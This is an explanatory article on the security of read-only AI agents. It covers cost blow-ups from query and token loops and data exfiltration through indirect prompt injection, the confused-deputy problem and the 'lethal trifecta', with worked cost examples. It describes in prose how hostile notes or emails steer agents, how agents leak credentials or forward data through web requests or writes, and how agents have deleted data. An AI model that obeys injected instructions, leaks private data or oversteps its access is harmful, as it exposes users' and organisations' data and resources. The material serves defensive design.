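# Resource exhaustion and data exfiltration through read access granted to AI agents

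## What it means to give an AI agent read access

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, sending requests to outside software and receiving the results until it finishes a task. Companies connect agents to databases, document stores and mailboxes so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers drawn from the company's own records. Many of these connections give the agent only *read access*, which is permission to retrieve data from a system. An agent is *read-only* towards a system if it has read access but no permission to change the system. For example, it can look up a customer's order but cannot cancel it, so organisations often treat this access as safe.

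Read access still carries two risks. Reading uses computing capacity that somebody pays for or shares, and an agent can keep reading until the service fails or the budget runs out. Reading also copies private data into a system that hostile text can steer, and from there the data can reach people with no right to it. How serious each risk is depends on how the agent works and on where, if anywhere, its permissions are checked between the model and the data.

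### One question, followed through

Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks an AI agent why refunds rose last month. The program that runs the agent assembles a text for the model containing the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the analyst's question. One of the tools runs queries on the sales database. The model has no refund figures, so it produces a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the query tool and supplies a query, in this case for total refunds in each of the past two months. The program passes the query on and waits for the result, so the model never accesses the database directly.

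The query returns two rows. The program adds them to the text and runs the model again. The rows show that refunds did rise, and the model produces a second query that splits them by product. The new rows show that one product, a kettle, accounts for most of the increase. A third query fetches the notes that the kettle's buyers typed into the refund form, and many mention a cracked lid. On the fourth pass, the model produces an answer for the analyst instead of a tool call: refunds rose because a batch of kettles arrived with cracked lids.

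*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle more generally, with agents that repeatedly observe their environment, decide what to do and do it. Many systems follow a design called ReAct, short for "Reasoning and Acting". As *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes some intermediate reasoning, emits a tool call, waits for the output, and uses that output to decide the next step, so the number of reads is not fixed in advance. The refund question took three queries, but it might have taken thirty if the first results had been puzzling.

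The text the model receives at each step is its *context*, which grows as the task goes on. By the fourth pass in the refund case, it holds the standing instructions, the question, all three queries and their results. Models process text in *tokens*, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and vendors measure and bill model use by the token. The vendor therefore bills for the rows from the first query again on each later pass, in addition to anything the database's owner pays to run the query.

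Processing text as tokens also makes it hard for an agent to tell an order from a fact. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Unlike database software, it has no internal separation between "instructions" and "data". The kettle buyers' notes enter the same context as the company's own instructions, and Lan and colleagues call this mixing context flattening. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, or mark outside text as data, and David C considers such methods worthwhile. But they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he doubts that they will ever remove the problem completely.

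### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Software has to connect the agent to the database. Many developers now build these connectors to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and gave to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*.

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and a set of servers. The *host* is the application that the analyst uses. It manages the exchange with the model and keeps the full conversation. A *server* is a program that offers tools for using a particular system, such as the sales database. The host creates a separate *client* for each server, which carries messages only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole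 conversation or see into other servers.

This isolation keeps the servers apart, but the host still combines the data they return. An agent connected to a sales database, a mail system and a web browser can end up with rows, messages and web pages in one context.

Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The host gets the list of tools from the server, and the model chooses from it according to the task. Tools differ in how much choice they give the model. A narrow one might accept a month and return the refund total for that month. A sample tool in the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), accepts the text of any database query. With such a tool, the model's output determines what the agent tries to read, and the limits have to come from elsewhere.

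### Where the check happens

In a well-built system, the software that stores the data enforces the limits on an agent's access. For example, the server logs in to the sales database under an account, and the database checks each query against that account's rights, which specify the tables it may read and whether it may add, alter or delete rows. A query outside those rights returns an error and no data. File stores apply similar rules to folders, and mail systems to mailboxes. An administrator who wants a read-only agent gives it an account that has only the right to read. The agent then cannot change a row through that account, whatever text its context contains.

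Controls nearer to the model give less assurance. A company can write into the standing instructions that the agent should look only at refunds, but that sentence is only more text in the context and can't enforce the limit. The host can also show the analyst each tool call for approval, which the Model Context Protocol recommends. The protocol requires servers to control access and limit the rate of calls, but an organisation still has to find out whether the server it has installed does so. If a system looks up an agent's rights only once, when the agent starts, an attacker can go on exploiting an approval that should have lapsed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists this among the common design faults.

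In MCP, a server can also label a tool "read-only", which is easy to confuse with read-only permission. The label means that the tool does not modify its environment, but a dishonest server could put it on a tool that deletes files. The protocol's maintainers, on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, describe the label as a hint that helps a host decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. For a guarantee, they point to network controls or sandboxing, which means running software in a closed-off environment.

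Even an accurate label describes only one tool. The maintainers give the example of a tool for searching email, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself because the risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. Similarly, a read-only permission describes only part of what an agent can do. An agent with read-only access to the sales database may also have a tool that sends messages, and the phrase "read-only agent" tends to hide this.

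An agent may keep trying after a query fails. Model Context Protocol advises hosts to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can adjust the request and try again. This lets an agent recover from a misspelt column name, but an agent whose query fails on one table may also query a neighbouring one next, and it will receive any data there that the account can read.

### Whose account, and how far it reaches

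Agents often use a person's account. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people who give agents their own passwords, and organisations that run agents on an employee's computer under the employee's local account. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and open anything the employee can, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did so. Other teams give the agent an API key, a secret string that lets in any program that presents it. These keys are quick to set up, but they tend to give access to a whole service, and they remain valid for a long time.

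OAuth, the main method of authorisation in MCP, is a better arrangement because it lets a person delegate access to a program without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, a credential unrelated to the text tokens described above. The token can limit what the program can access, but someone still has to decide what to exclude. If the agent also has its own identity, the records can show that it acted and on whose behalf. NIST favours this approach but warns that moving to a modern protocol does not by itself narrow the access granted.

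Organisations often give an AI agent more read access than it needs because they want it working soon, reuse roles designed for large groups of staff, and let old rights pile up without withdrawing them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Nobody setting up the refund agent could have known that the question would lead to the comments of kettle buyers. If the administrator grants access to the monthly totals alone, the agent gets stuck at the second query, while access to the entire sales database lets it answer the question but also read every customer's address. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, an account gets only the rights its task requires, which presupposes that someone can say what those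 rights are. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

Broad read access matters more when an agent uses the account than when a person does. An analyst who may read a whole database will probably open a few tables in a week, while NIST notes that agents can far surpass people in speed and scale. If one agent serves many staff through a single powerful account, a junior employee may also obtain records through the agent that their own account couldn't open. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act on their behalf.

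### Three aims of security, and two terms

Information security has three traditional aims. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), the US federal standard for rating information, defines each by its loss. A loss of *confidentiality* is the unauthorised disclosure of information. A loss of *integrity* is its unauthorised modification or destruction. A loss of *availability* means that people can't reliably reach or use a system or the information in it.

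Withholding write permission mainly protects integrity, because the refund agent cannot alter or delete sales records. It also gives availability some protection, since deleted records are unavailable. But the restriction does not limit how many queries the agent runs or where the results go.

How much a read-only grant exposes depends on the information. The federal standard rates the three aims separately. In one of its examples, a law enforcement body judges that a loss of confidentiality in its investigative files would have a high impact, while the other two losses would have a moderate impact. A read-only grant to such files still allows the most serious of the three losses. For each aim, the standard also gives a system the highest rating of any information in it. The standard predates AI agents, but the same reasoning would give an agent's context the rating of its most sensitive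 item. Combining data may make it more sensitive still, and Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to rate data that an agent has gathered from several places and whether the user has a right to see the combined result.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only the ability to write something the agent later retrieves, such as a web page, an email or, in the refund case, a note on a refund form. Because the agent acts with its own rights, Kashyap and colleagues compare the result to the confused deputy, with a stranger in the junior employee's place.

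*Exfiltration* is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. It requires an *outbound channel*, which is any way for information to leave the agent's environment. An email tool is one such channel, and so is a tool that only fetches web pages, because every request sends some information to whoever runs the site. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines an outbound channel with private data and untrusted content.

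## Why removing write permission leaves two risks

Removing write permission stops an AI agent from changing data, but the agent can still exhaust resources or leak data. Reading uses resources and copies data into the agent's context, and a request for data can itself carry information out of the system.

### Reading uses resources

To answer a query, a database finds rows, sorts or combines them, and sends them back. The processor time, memory and network traffic this takes either cost money or use capacity that other people share. A read-only permission restricts what kind of operation the agent may run, but doesn't limit how much work the database does. Suppose the analyst asks for duplicate orders, and the agent writes an inefficient query that makes the database compare every order with every other. For a million orders, that is about 500 billion pairs. The read-only permission allows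 this query because it doesn't change any data.

The model must also process the query results, and this work grows faster than the number of queries because each pass includes all the earlier results. Suppose each result is *r* tokens long and the agent makes *n* queries before it answers. The model then processes the first result *n* times, the second *n* − 1 times, and so on down to once for the last, for a total of *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The three queries in the refund case come to 6*r* tokens, and thirty queries would come to 465*r*. Ten times as many queries would thus mean about 78 times as much text to process, unless the host trims old results.

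Read access can run up a large bill without an attacker. *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the security community OWASP, gives a hypothetical example in which customers only download files. The company stores the files with a cloud provider and uses a cache, which holds copies of files up to 15 GB, to keep traffic costs down. An update increases one file to 18 GB, too large for the cache, and every customer downloads the new version. The monthly bill rises from about $13 to $8,000, and the company had set neither a cost alert nor a spending limit. Removing the customers' write permission would not have lowered the bill, because they were only downloading files.

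Administrators can also limit how much computing an agent uses, with a time limit on each query, a quota of requests or a cap on spending. These limits are set separately, so removing write permission does not turn them on.

### The copy in the context

Once the database returns rows to the agent, they become text in the agent's context, and the database no longer controls who sees them. Even if the shop bars its marketing staff from the table of customers' addresses, they can still see an address that the agent includes in a summary they read.

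Test tasks in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) show how this can happen by accident, even when the agent has permission for each read. In one, the agent legitimately needs to read a system's credentials to debug a database connection. Later in the conversation, the user asks for a document with the database's host and a service's address, and the agent includes the credentials because they are still in its context. In another, the user asks which tools the agent has been using, and the agent reads a log and repeats credentials that earlier tool calls had left there.

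Smartphones provide a stricter test because their operating systems stop apps from reading each other's private storage. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone on its owner's behalf. A malicious app could obtain another app's data without breaking this protection or gaining any new permission, because the agent had legitimate access to both apps and could carry what it saw in one into the other. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model with the lowest overall leak rate, leaked data in more than 80% of attempts for each of the three attack patterns.

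Human readers also take away what they have read, and no database can prevent that. Organisations accept this risk because employees have judgement and a contract, and remember little of a large table. An agent's context holds the rows word for word, next to text from strangers that may influence what the agent does with the rows. OWASP's 2026 guidance for applications built on language models therefore advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, which is material the model receives but the user does not see. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, nothing in the context should be treated as secret. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that hidden context should not be the only control on who may do what.

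### Requests that carry information

To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to the computer that holds it, and whoever runs that computer can record it. Addresses often contain search terms or account numbers, and they can contain other text. Even looking something up can therefore send information out of the shop. If the refund agent searches the web for the kettle supplier's name and "cracked lid", the search company learns that the shop may have a problem with that supplier.

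Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers the possible routes for data exfiltration almost limitless. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Permission prompts give little protection. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that users who approve a "web search" or "document retrieval" tool approve the whole capability without seeing the addresses and search terms the agent will send.

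The read-only account on the sales database does not restrict this request, because the agent sends it to a different system through a different tool.

### The confused deputy

An outsider who wants the data has no account, so they still have to get the agent to send it using its own account. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to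 write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

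Hardy's compiler did its damage by writing, but a deputy can also do harm just by reading. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that covers both. Let *R* be the set of (party, resource) pairs for which the rules allow access. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource on a user's behalf, (agent, resource) is in *R*, and (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, a user has no right to open the personnel database, but an agent with administrative access tells the user everyone's salary without changing anything in the database.

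Checking the user's rights instead of the agent's remedies that case, but it does not work against indirect prompt injection, where the user may be fully entitled to the data. The analyst at the shop and the agent are both allowed to read the sales records, so every query passes the check, even one prompted by a note on a refund form. Lan and colleagues explain that the uncertainty in Hardy's case was about whom the deputy was serving, whereas here it is about what the user meant. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly defines the threat as an authorised agent being used in a way that nobody with authority intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions, for the same reason, that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

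Agents also differ from Hardy's compiler in two ways described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). An agent's choices depend on chance and on the text it is given, and its authority may pass through several people and programs. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting an action such as a payment. The agent passes the request, but not its own read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment system receives a valid credential and carries out the transaction. A read-only agent can therefore still cause changes if it can delegate work to an agent that is allowed to make them.

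David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which engineers can repair. He recommends safeguards outside the model and cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the refund agent would have only a kettle buyer's rights once it read the buyers' notes. That would stop a leak of the sales records, but it would also stop the agent from querying them again for the analyst.

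### Taking away one part of the lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent into sending out private data if the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, which do not include permission to change that data. If the refund agent had a tool for fetching web pages as well as its read-only account, it would have all three, because the sales records are private, strangers write the refund notes, and a fetch can carry information out.

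If the agent couldn't read the private data, a hostile note could still steer it, but there would be little worth stealing. The agent could still give the analyst a false answer or leak the analyst's question, which might be confidential. This option wouldn't work for the shop, which needs the agent to read its sales records.

Removing the untrusted content would stop strangers from giving the agent instructions, but the agent could still disclose something by mistake, as with the credentials copied into a document. Untrusted content is also hard to remove from a system that only reads, because private records often contain text from outside. An inbox holds other people's messages, and a sales database holds whatever customers typed. The shop could let the agent see only columns of numbers and dates, but then it would never have learned about the cracked lids.

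If the shop removes the outbound channel instead, a hostile note may still lead the agent to collect private records, but the records go no further than the analyst's screen. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the outbound channel. One of the most recent at the time was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison warns that these fixes do not protect people who combine tools from different sources, as the Model Context Protocol encourages.

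Breaking the trifecta does not prevent resource exhaustion. An agent with a single read-only database connection, no exposure to outside text and no internet access can still run up a bill or slow the database down for everyone else.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule and broadens it. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session, meaning a stretch of work with one context. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". If a task needs all three at once, Meta says the agent should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

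The rule treats changing things and communicating outward as a single property, which an agent has if it can do either. An agent that can still fetch web pages therefore has this property even without write permission. Meta's example of a travel assistant confirms this reading. The assistant searches the web and holds a customer's private details, so it must not have this property too. Meta therefore requires a person to confirm every booking or payment, which deals with changes of state. To stop information leaving through a fetch, it also limits web requests to addresses from trusted sources, excluding any that the agent has put together itself.

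Meta also allows an agent to move from one combination to another during a session. An agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with its outside communication disabled. Text from the web might still influence the agent after the switch, but the agent could not send anything out. The refund agent would have to look up the supplier before opening the sales database, which works only if the analyst knows in advance what to look up.

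Willison welcomed the rule, writing in *New prompt injection papers* that the addition of "changing state" covered attacks through tools that the trifecta leaves out. He soon found a fault, which he also posted on Hacker News as simonw (2025). Meta's diagram marks any two properties together as safe, but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm, such as deleting a public website, without seeing private data. This objection favours read-only access, since withdrawing write permission removes that danger.

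Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. None of the properties concerns quantity, so an agent that queries a private database all night, with no outside text and no outbound channel, satisfies the rule because it has only one of the properties.

### What read-only access does prevent

The strongest reason to withhold write permission is that agents make mistakes. If an agent with a read-only account misunderstands a request to tidy up old orders, it cannot delete them. The security company Cyera has counted incidents in which agents deleted data.

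Removing write permission also closes any outbound channel that depends on writing. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the hosted database provider Supabase, describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis where hostile text in a database led a developer's agent to copy private data into a field that the attacker could see. In a note on this case dated 6 July, Willison (2025) observes that a read-only setting removes one part of the trifecta, because the data reached the attacker through a write. Supabase recommends that setting in its documentation.

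OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives a similar example, in which an assistant only needs to summarise incoming emails, but its mail tool can also send them. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP notes that logging in to the mail service with read-only rights would prevent this. But the assistant could still leak the messages through a web tool, if it had one.

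A read-only agent also cannot plant hostile text in the database for other agents to read. If the refund agent could write to customer records, a single hostile note might affect every agent that later read it.

### Why "only SELECT" can promise too much

These benefits depend on how the organisation enforces the restriction. SQL, the usual language for database queries, retrieves rows with a command called SELECT, so a developer may try to make an agent read-only by checking the text of each query and passing on only SELECT statements. This check is easy to write, but it tests only the type of statement. A SELECT statement can still do more than fetch data, because it can call functions, small programs that the database runs while it works out the result, and some functions have side effects.

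Databases have their own read-only modes, which are firmer but still define "read-only" in a particular way. The *SET TRANSACTION* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, defines a read-only transaction by the commands it disallows. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as one unit. A read-only transaction disallows commands that add, change or delete rows, alter the database's structure, or grant or revoke rights, except for some writes to temporary tables. PostgreSQL also blocks two commands that run other commands if what they would run is disallowed, so it checks more than the first word of a statement. According to the manual, this is still a broad notion of read-only, and the database may write some things to disk.

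Read-only mode does not prevent a query from having any effects. For example, a database may need temporary disk space to sort a large set of sales records, even though the records themselves don't change. This is usually not a problem, but an agent that fills the disk with temporary files can still interrupt the service.

A database account with narrow rights is a better boundary than a check on the query's text, because the administrator can choose which tables the account may read and which functions it may run. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions on the identity that the tool uses to log in to the database. In its example, an agent that recommends products can read only the products table. Such an account limits what the agent can leak, but it doesn't limit the resources each query can use.

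### Where the risks fit in OWASP's list

OWASP keeps a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on large language models, and many security teams use it to set priorities. The list covers both risks of read access, although neither fits exactly into a single category.

*Excessive agency* covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output. OWASP traces it to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, or too much freedom to act without approval. It can involve reading as well as changing data. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant to read the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's files. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's categories to older classes of attack, pairing prompt injection with the confused deputy, sensitive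 information disclosure with exfiltration, and excessive agency with unauthorised action and privilege escalation. A single leak from a read-only agent could involve all of these.

Resource exhaustion falls under *unbounded consumption*, a category that includes *denial of wallet*, in which an attacker harms a victim by running up usage charges. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the problem as an application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. This definition covers the tokens used in a long series of reads, but it does not clearly cover an agent that runs the model only twice and exhausts the database with a single query.

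The 2026 edition, which OWASP published in August, comes closer. Invicti reports that it describes the category as attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing but make the victim pay for expensive computation, and that chains of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol multiply the expense. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and the edition calls for spending caps and for circuit breakers that stop an individual agent. This account still centres on attackers, although an agent can also overspend when answering a legitimate question.

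Both categories rose in the new edition, excessive agency from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. The ranks reflect expert opinion more than frequency, because OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection kept first place because of the vote, and would have fallen off the list if OWASP had used only the incident data. OWASP attributes this to good defences, which keep successful attacks out of the databases. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the vote and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency.

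The two categories also call for different controls. In its 2025 texts, OWASP recommends rate limits to prevent unbounded consumption, but for excessive agency it lists them only among measures that reduce the damage. Rate limits lower the cost of running an agent, but a single request may be enough to leak a password.

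## What reading costs, from price lists and bills

When an agent reads a database, the organisation usually pays the database provider for running the queries and the model vendor for the tokens. Both publish their prices, so the organisation can estimate an agent's cost before connecting it.

### Paying for data scanned

BigQuery is Google's data warehouse, a database built for analysing very large tables. By default, Google charges for the amount of data each query processes. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a rate of $6.25 per tebibyte (TiB), with the first TiB free each month. A tebibyte is 2^40 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes.

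The size of the answer does not affect this charge. BigQuery stores tables by column, and the customer pays for all the data in the columns a query selects. Suppose the online shop keeps a 5 TiB table of orders there. A query that selects every column costs $31.25 once the free allowance is used up, whether it returns ten rows or ten million. If the date and refund columns make up 2% of the table, a query that selects only those two costs about 63 cents.

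On most BigQuery tables, a SQL query's LIMIT clause caps the number of rows returned but does not reduce the charge, because BigQuery still reads the selected columns in full. Clustered tables, which BigQuery keeps sorted by chosen columns, are an exception. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, BigQuery stops scanning a clustered table when it has enough data for the result, and the customer pays only for the data scanned. Partitioning, which divides a table by date or a similar value, can also lower the cost of a query that filters on that value. An agent that does not know how a table is arranged may miss these savings.

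Google also advises customers to use its free preview, rather than a query, to see what a table contains. But an agent whose only tool runs queries has to query the table to find out.

Google does not charge for a query that returns an error or one that it can answer from stored results. A customer who cancels a query can still owe up to the full price. Google bills whoever runs the query, even if the data belongs to someone else. An agent with read access to a free public dataset can therefore run up charges for its own organisation.

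### Two bills

HTTP Archive records how websites are built and publishes the data through BigQuery. In early 2024, a user called Tim reported in *Warning*, a post on the project's forum, that running a script on its historical data for two hours had led to a $14,000 bill. The forum index dates the thread's last message to 22 February 2024.

One of the dataset's maintainers replied that $14,000 corresponds to about 2.5 petabytes. This agrees with the price list, since $14,000 at $6.25 per TiB pays for 2,240 TiB, or 2.46 petabytes. The maintainer did not know which query Tim had run, but showed one of similar cost, for which Google's web page displayed an estimate of 2.66 petabytes. Tim had used a Python script, which showed no estimate. Cost controls were off by default, and HTTP Archive could not set them for its users because only the customer's own Google project can enforce them.

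The other bill comes from RisingWave Labs' *BigQuery's Ridiculous Pricing Model Cost Us $10,000 in Just 22 Seconds!* The company was helping a customer sample a large public table of cryptocurrency records. It ran a query three times, with a LIMIT clause as a precaution, and Google charged $9,847.24 for 1,576.56 TB.

These figures fit the published price. Subtracting the free unit leaves 1,575.56 units, which cost $9,847.25 at $6.25 each, one cent more than the bill. The "TB" on the bill must therefore mean tebibytes, since the same number of ordinary terabytes would have cost about $8,955.

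RisingWave Labs says each query scanned 509.89 TB, but three such queries total 1,529.67 TB, which leaves about $290 of the bill unexplained. The query also exported its results to a storage service, so it did more than read, although the charge was for the data scanned. The company sells a data product. Its complaint that filtering never lowers a BigQuery bill contradicts Google's documentation on partitioned and clustered tables. Its complaint about LIMIT is correct for ordinary tables.

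Tim ran a script and RisingWave's staff ran three queries, both without an agent. The two cases still show what a careless read can cost, because the price is the same whether a person or an agent runs it. Agents have also reportedly run up bills, one of them for $50,000.

### What an agent adds

An agent can write its next query seconds after the last result arrives, and it may run dozens of queries to answer one question. Google does not charge for an identical query that it can answer from stored results, but an agent searching for something usually changes its query between attempts, so BigQuery scans the data again.

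In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 ordinary business tasks, such as forecasting pay or finding fraudulent accounts, on a simulated food delivery company's data warehouse in BigQuery. Over 9,869 runs, the agents scanned 986 TiB, which comes to $6,160 at Google's list price. The models cost another $14,502. An average run therefore cost about 62 cents for queries and $1.47 for the model.

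These sums are small, partly because the warehouse held only 941 GB and the researchers limited each query to 20 GiB, which costs about 12 cents. They did not limit the number of queries, and one run with the model Muse Spark 1.3 cost $11.36 in queries alone. At a maximum of 12 cents each, that takes more than 90 queries, and the run scanned about twice as much data as the warehouse held.

Running an agent on a cheap model could still be costly, because the warehouse queries could cost more than the model. A task run with GPT-6 Luna cost 6 cents for the model and 65 cents for the queries, so the warehouse accounted for 92% of the cost. With Claude Opus 5.5, a far more expensive model, the warehouse's share was 15%. With Muse Spark 1.3, 57% of the warehouse cost went to tasks that scored below 5 out of 100.

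The chance of a sudden, very large bill depends more on the size of the largest table than on the agent's habits. An agent would have to scan a 1 TiB table in full 1,600 times to spend $10,000, but four full scans would be enough on a table as large as the one RisingWave queried.

### The token cost of a loop

In a long task, the model can cost more than the database, because the host resends the starting text as well as all the earlier results at each step. Let *c* be the number of tokens in the context at the first step and *d* the number that each step adds. Step *n* then processes *c* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens, and the total input for *n* steps is:

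*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

In a short task such as the refund question, the first term is often larger. In a long one, the second term is larger because it grows with the square of the number of steps. Oz describes the same growth in the cost of long sessions in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, a post from the database company Upstash.

Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. A hundred steps use 1 million tokens for the starting context and 9.9 million for what the steps add, 10.9 million in total. Two hundred steps use 41.8 million, almost four times as many. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices that model at $8 per million input tokens, so the two loops would cost $87.20 and $334.40.

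Caching greatly reduces these costs. The vendor stores the processed form of earlier text and charges less to reuse it than to process it again. For Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of 1.25 times the input price for a cache that lasts five minutes, which would be $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2.

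If the earlier text is in the cache at every step, the 100-step loop writes 208,000 tokens to the cache once, for $2.08, and reads the other 10.7 million from it, for $2.14. The total is $4.22 instead of $87.20. The 200-step loop costs $12.36, so with caching, doubling the steps roughly triples the bill instead of quadrupling it.

Developers have to turn caching on. If a slow query or a wait for a person's approval delays the agent by more than five minutes, the cache expires and the next step must write the whole context to it again. At step 100 that costs $2.08, compared with about 6 cents if the cache hasn't expired. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price.

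The choice of model makes an even larger difference. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists input at $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the input price doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, a length the example reaches at step 133. The table applies the higher long-context rate to both OpenAI models from that step. Anthropic has no such surcharge.

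| Cost of input tokens | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $87.20 | $334.40 |
| Fable 5.2, every step cached | $4.22 | $12.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $109.00 | $649.88 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no caching | $1.09 | $6.50 |

These figures leave out the text the model writes. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, so writing 500 tokens per step would add $2 to the shorter loop and $4 to the longer one. Hosts that trim or summarise old results will pay less than the formula gives. Real tasks may also need fewer steps. In Argo-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82 steps and $4.71 per task.

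A single loop is therefore unlikely to ruin a company. The larger risk is many loops at once or a loop that nobody stops. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents started by another agent. A thousand loops of 100 steps each would cost $4,220 with caching and $87,200 without it. An attacker may also try to lengthen a loop.

### Running out without a bill

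Many databases run on a server that the company owns or rents at a fixed price. An extra query on such a server adds nothing to the bill, but it takes capacity from other queries. If the refund agent compares every order with every other on the shop's main database, checkout may slow down for customers.

Connections can run out too. A database limits how many it accepts at once, and PostgreSQL's default limit is 100. An agent that runs many queries in parallel, or a group of agents that each hold a connection open, can use them all. The database then refuses new connections, including those from the shop's website, even though the agents haven't changed any data.

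Reads can also interfere with maintenance. PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows while a running query might need them, so a query that runs for hours prevents the database from removing them. A long read can delay a change to a table's structure, and later queries on the table may then wait behind that change.

Cloud warehouses have similar limits. BigQuery measures computing capacity in slots, which are virtual processors, and all on-demand queries in a project generally share up to 2,000 of them. Customers can instead pay for slots by the hour and set a maximum. At the Enterprise edition's listed price of $0.06 per slot per hour, a maximum of 100 slots limits the cost to $6 an hour, however much data an agent scans. The agent shares those 100 slots with everyone else, so queries may run slowly.

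A common remedy is a *read replica*, a second copy of the database that receives changes from the main one and only answers queries. If the refund agent uses a replica, its queries cannot take processor time or connections from the checkout. They can still slow other users of the replica, such as the finance team preparing reports. In PostgreSQL, a long query may also conflict with changes arriving from the main database, and the replica must then delay the changes or cancel the query.

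The replica does not lower the token bill. It also does not reduce the risk of a leak, because it holds the same customer records as the original.

### Limits on each query

BigQuery can estimate how much data a query will process without running it (a *dry run*). This would have warned both Tim and RisingWave, but an estimate doesn't stop a query unless a person or program acts on it. BigQuery's Python software would have given Tim an estimate only if the script had requested one, and in bytes rather than dollars. An agent allowed to decide whether to check an estimate could also ignore it.

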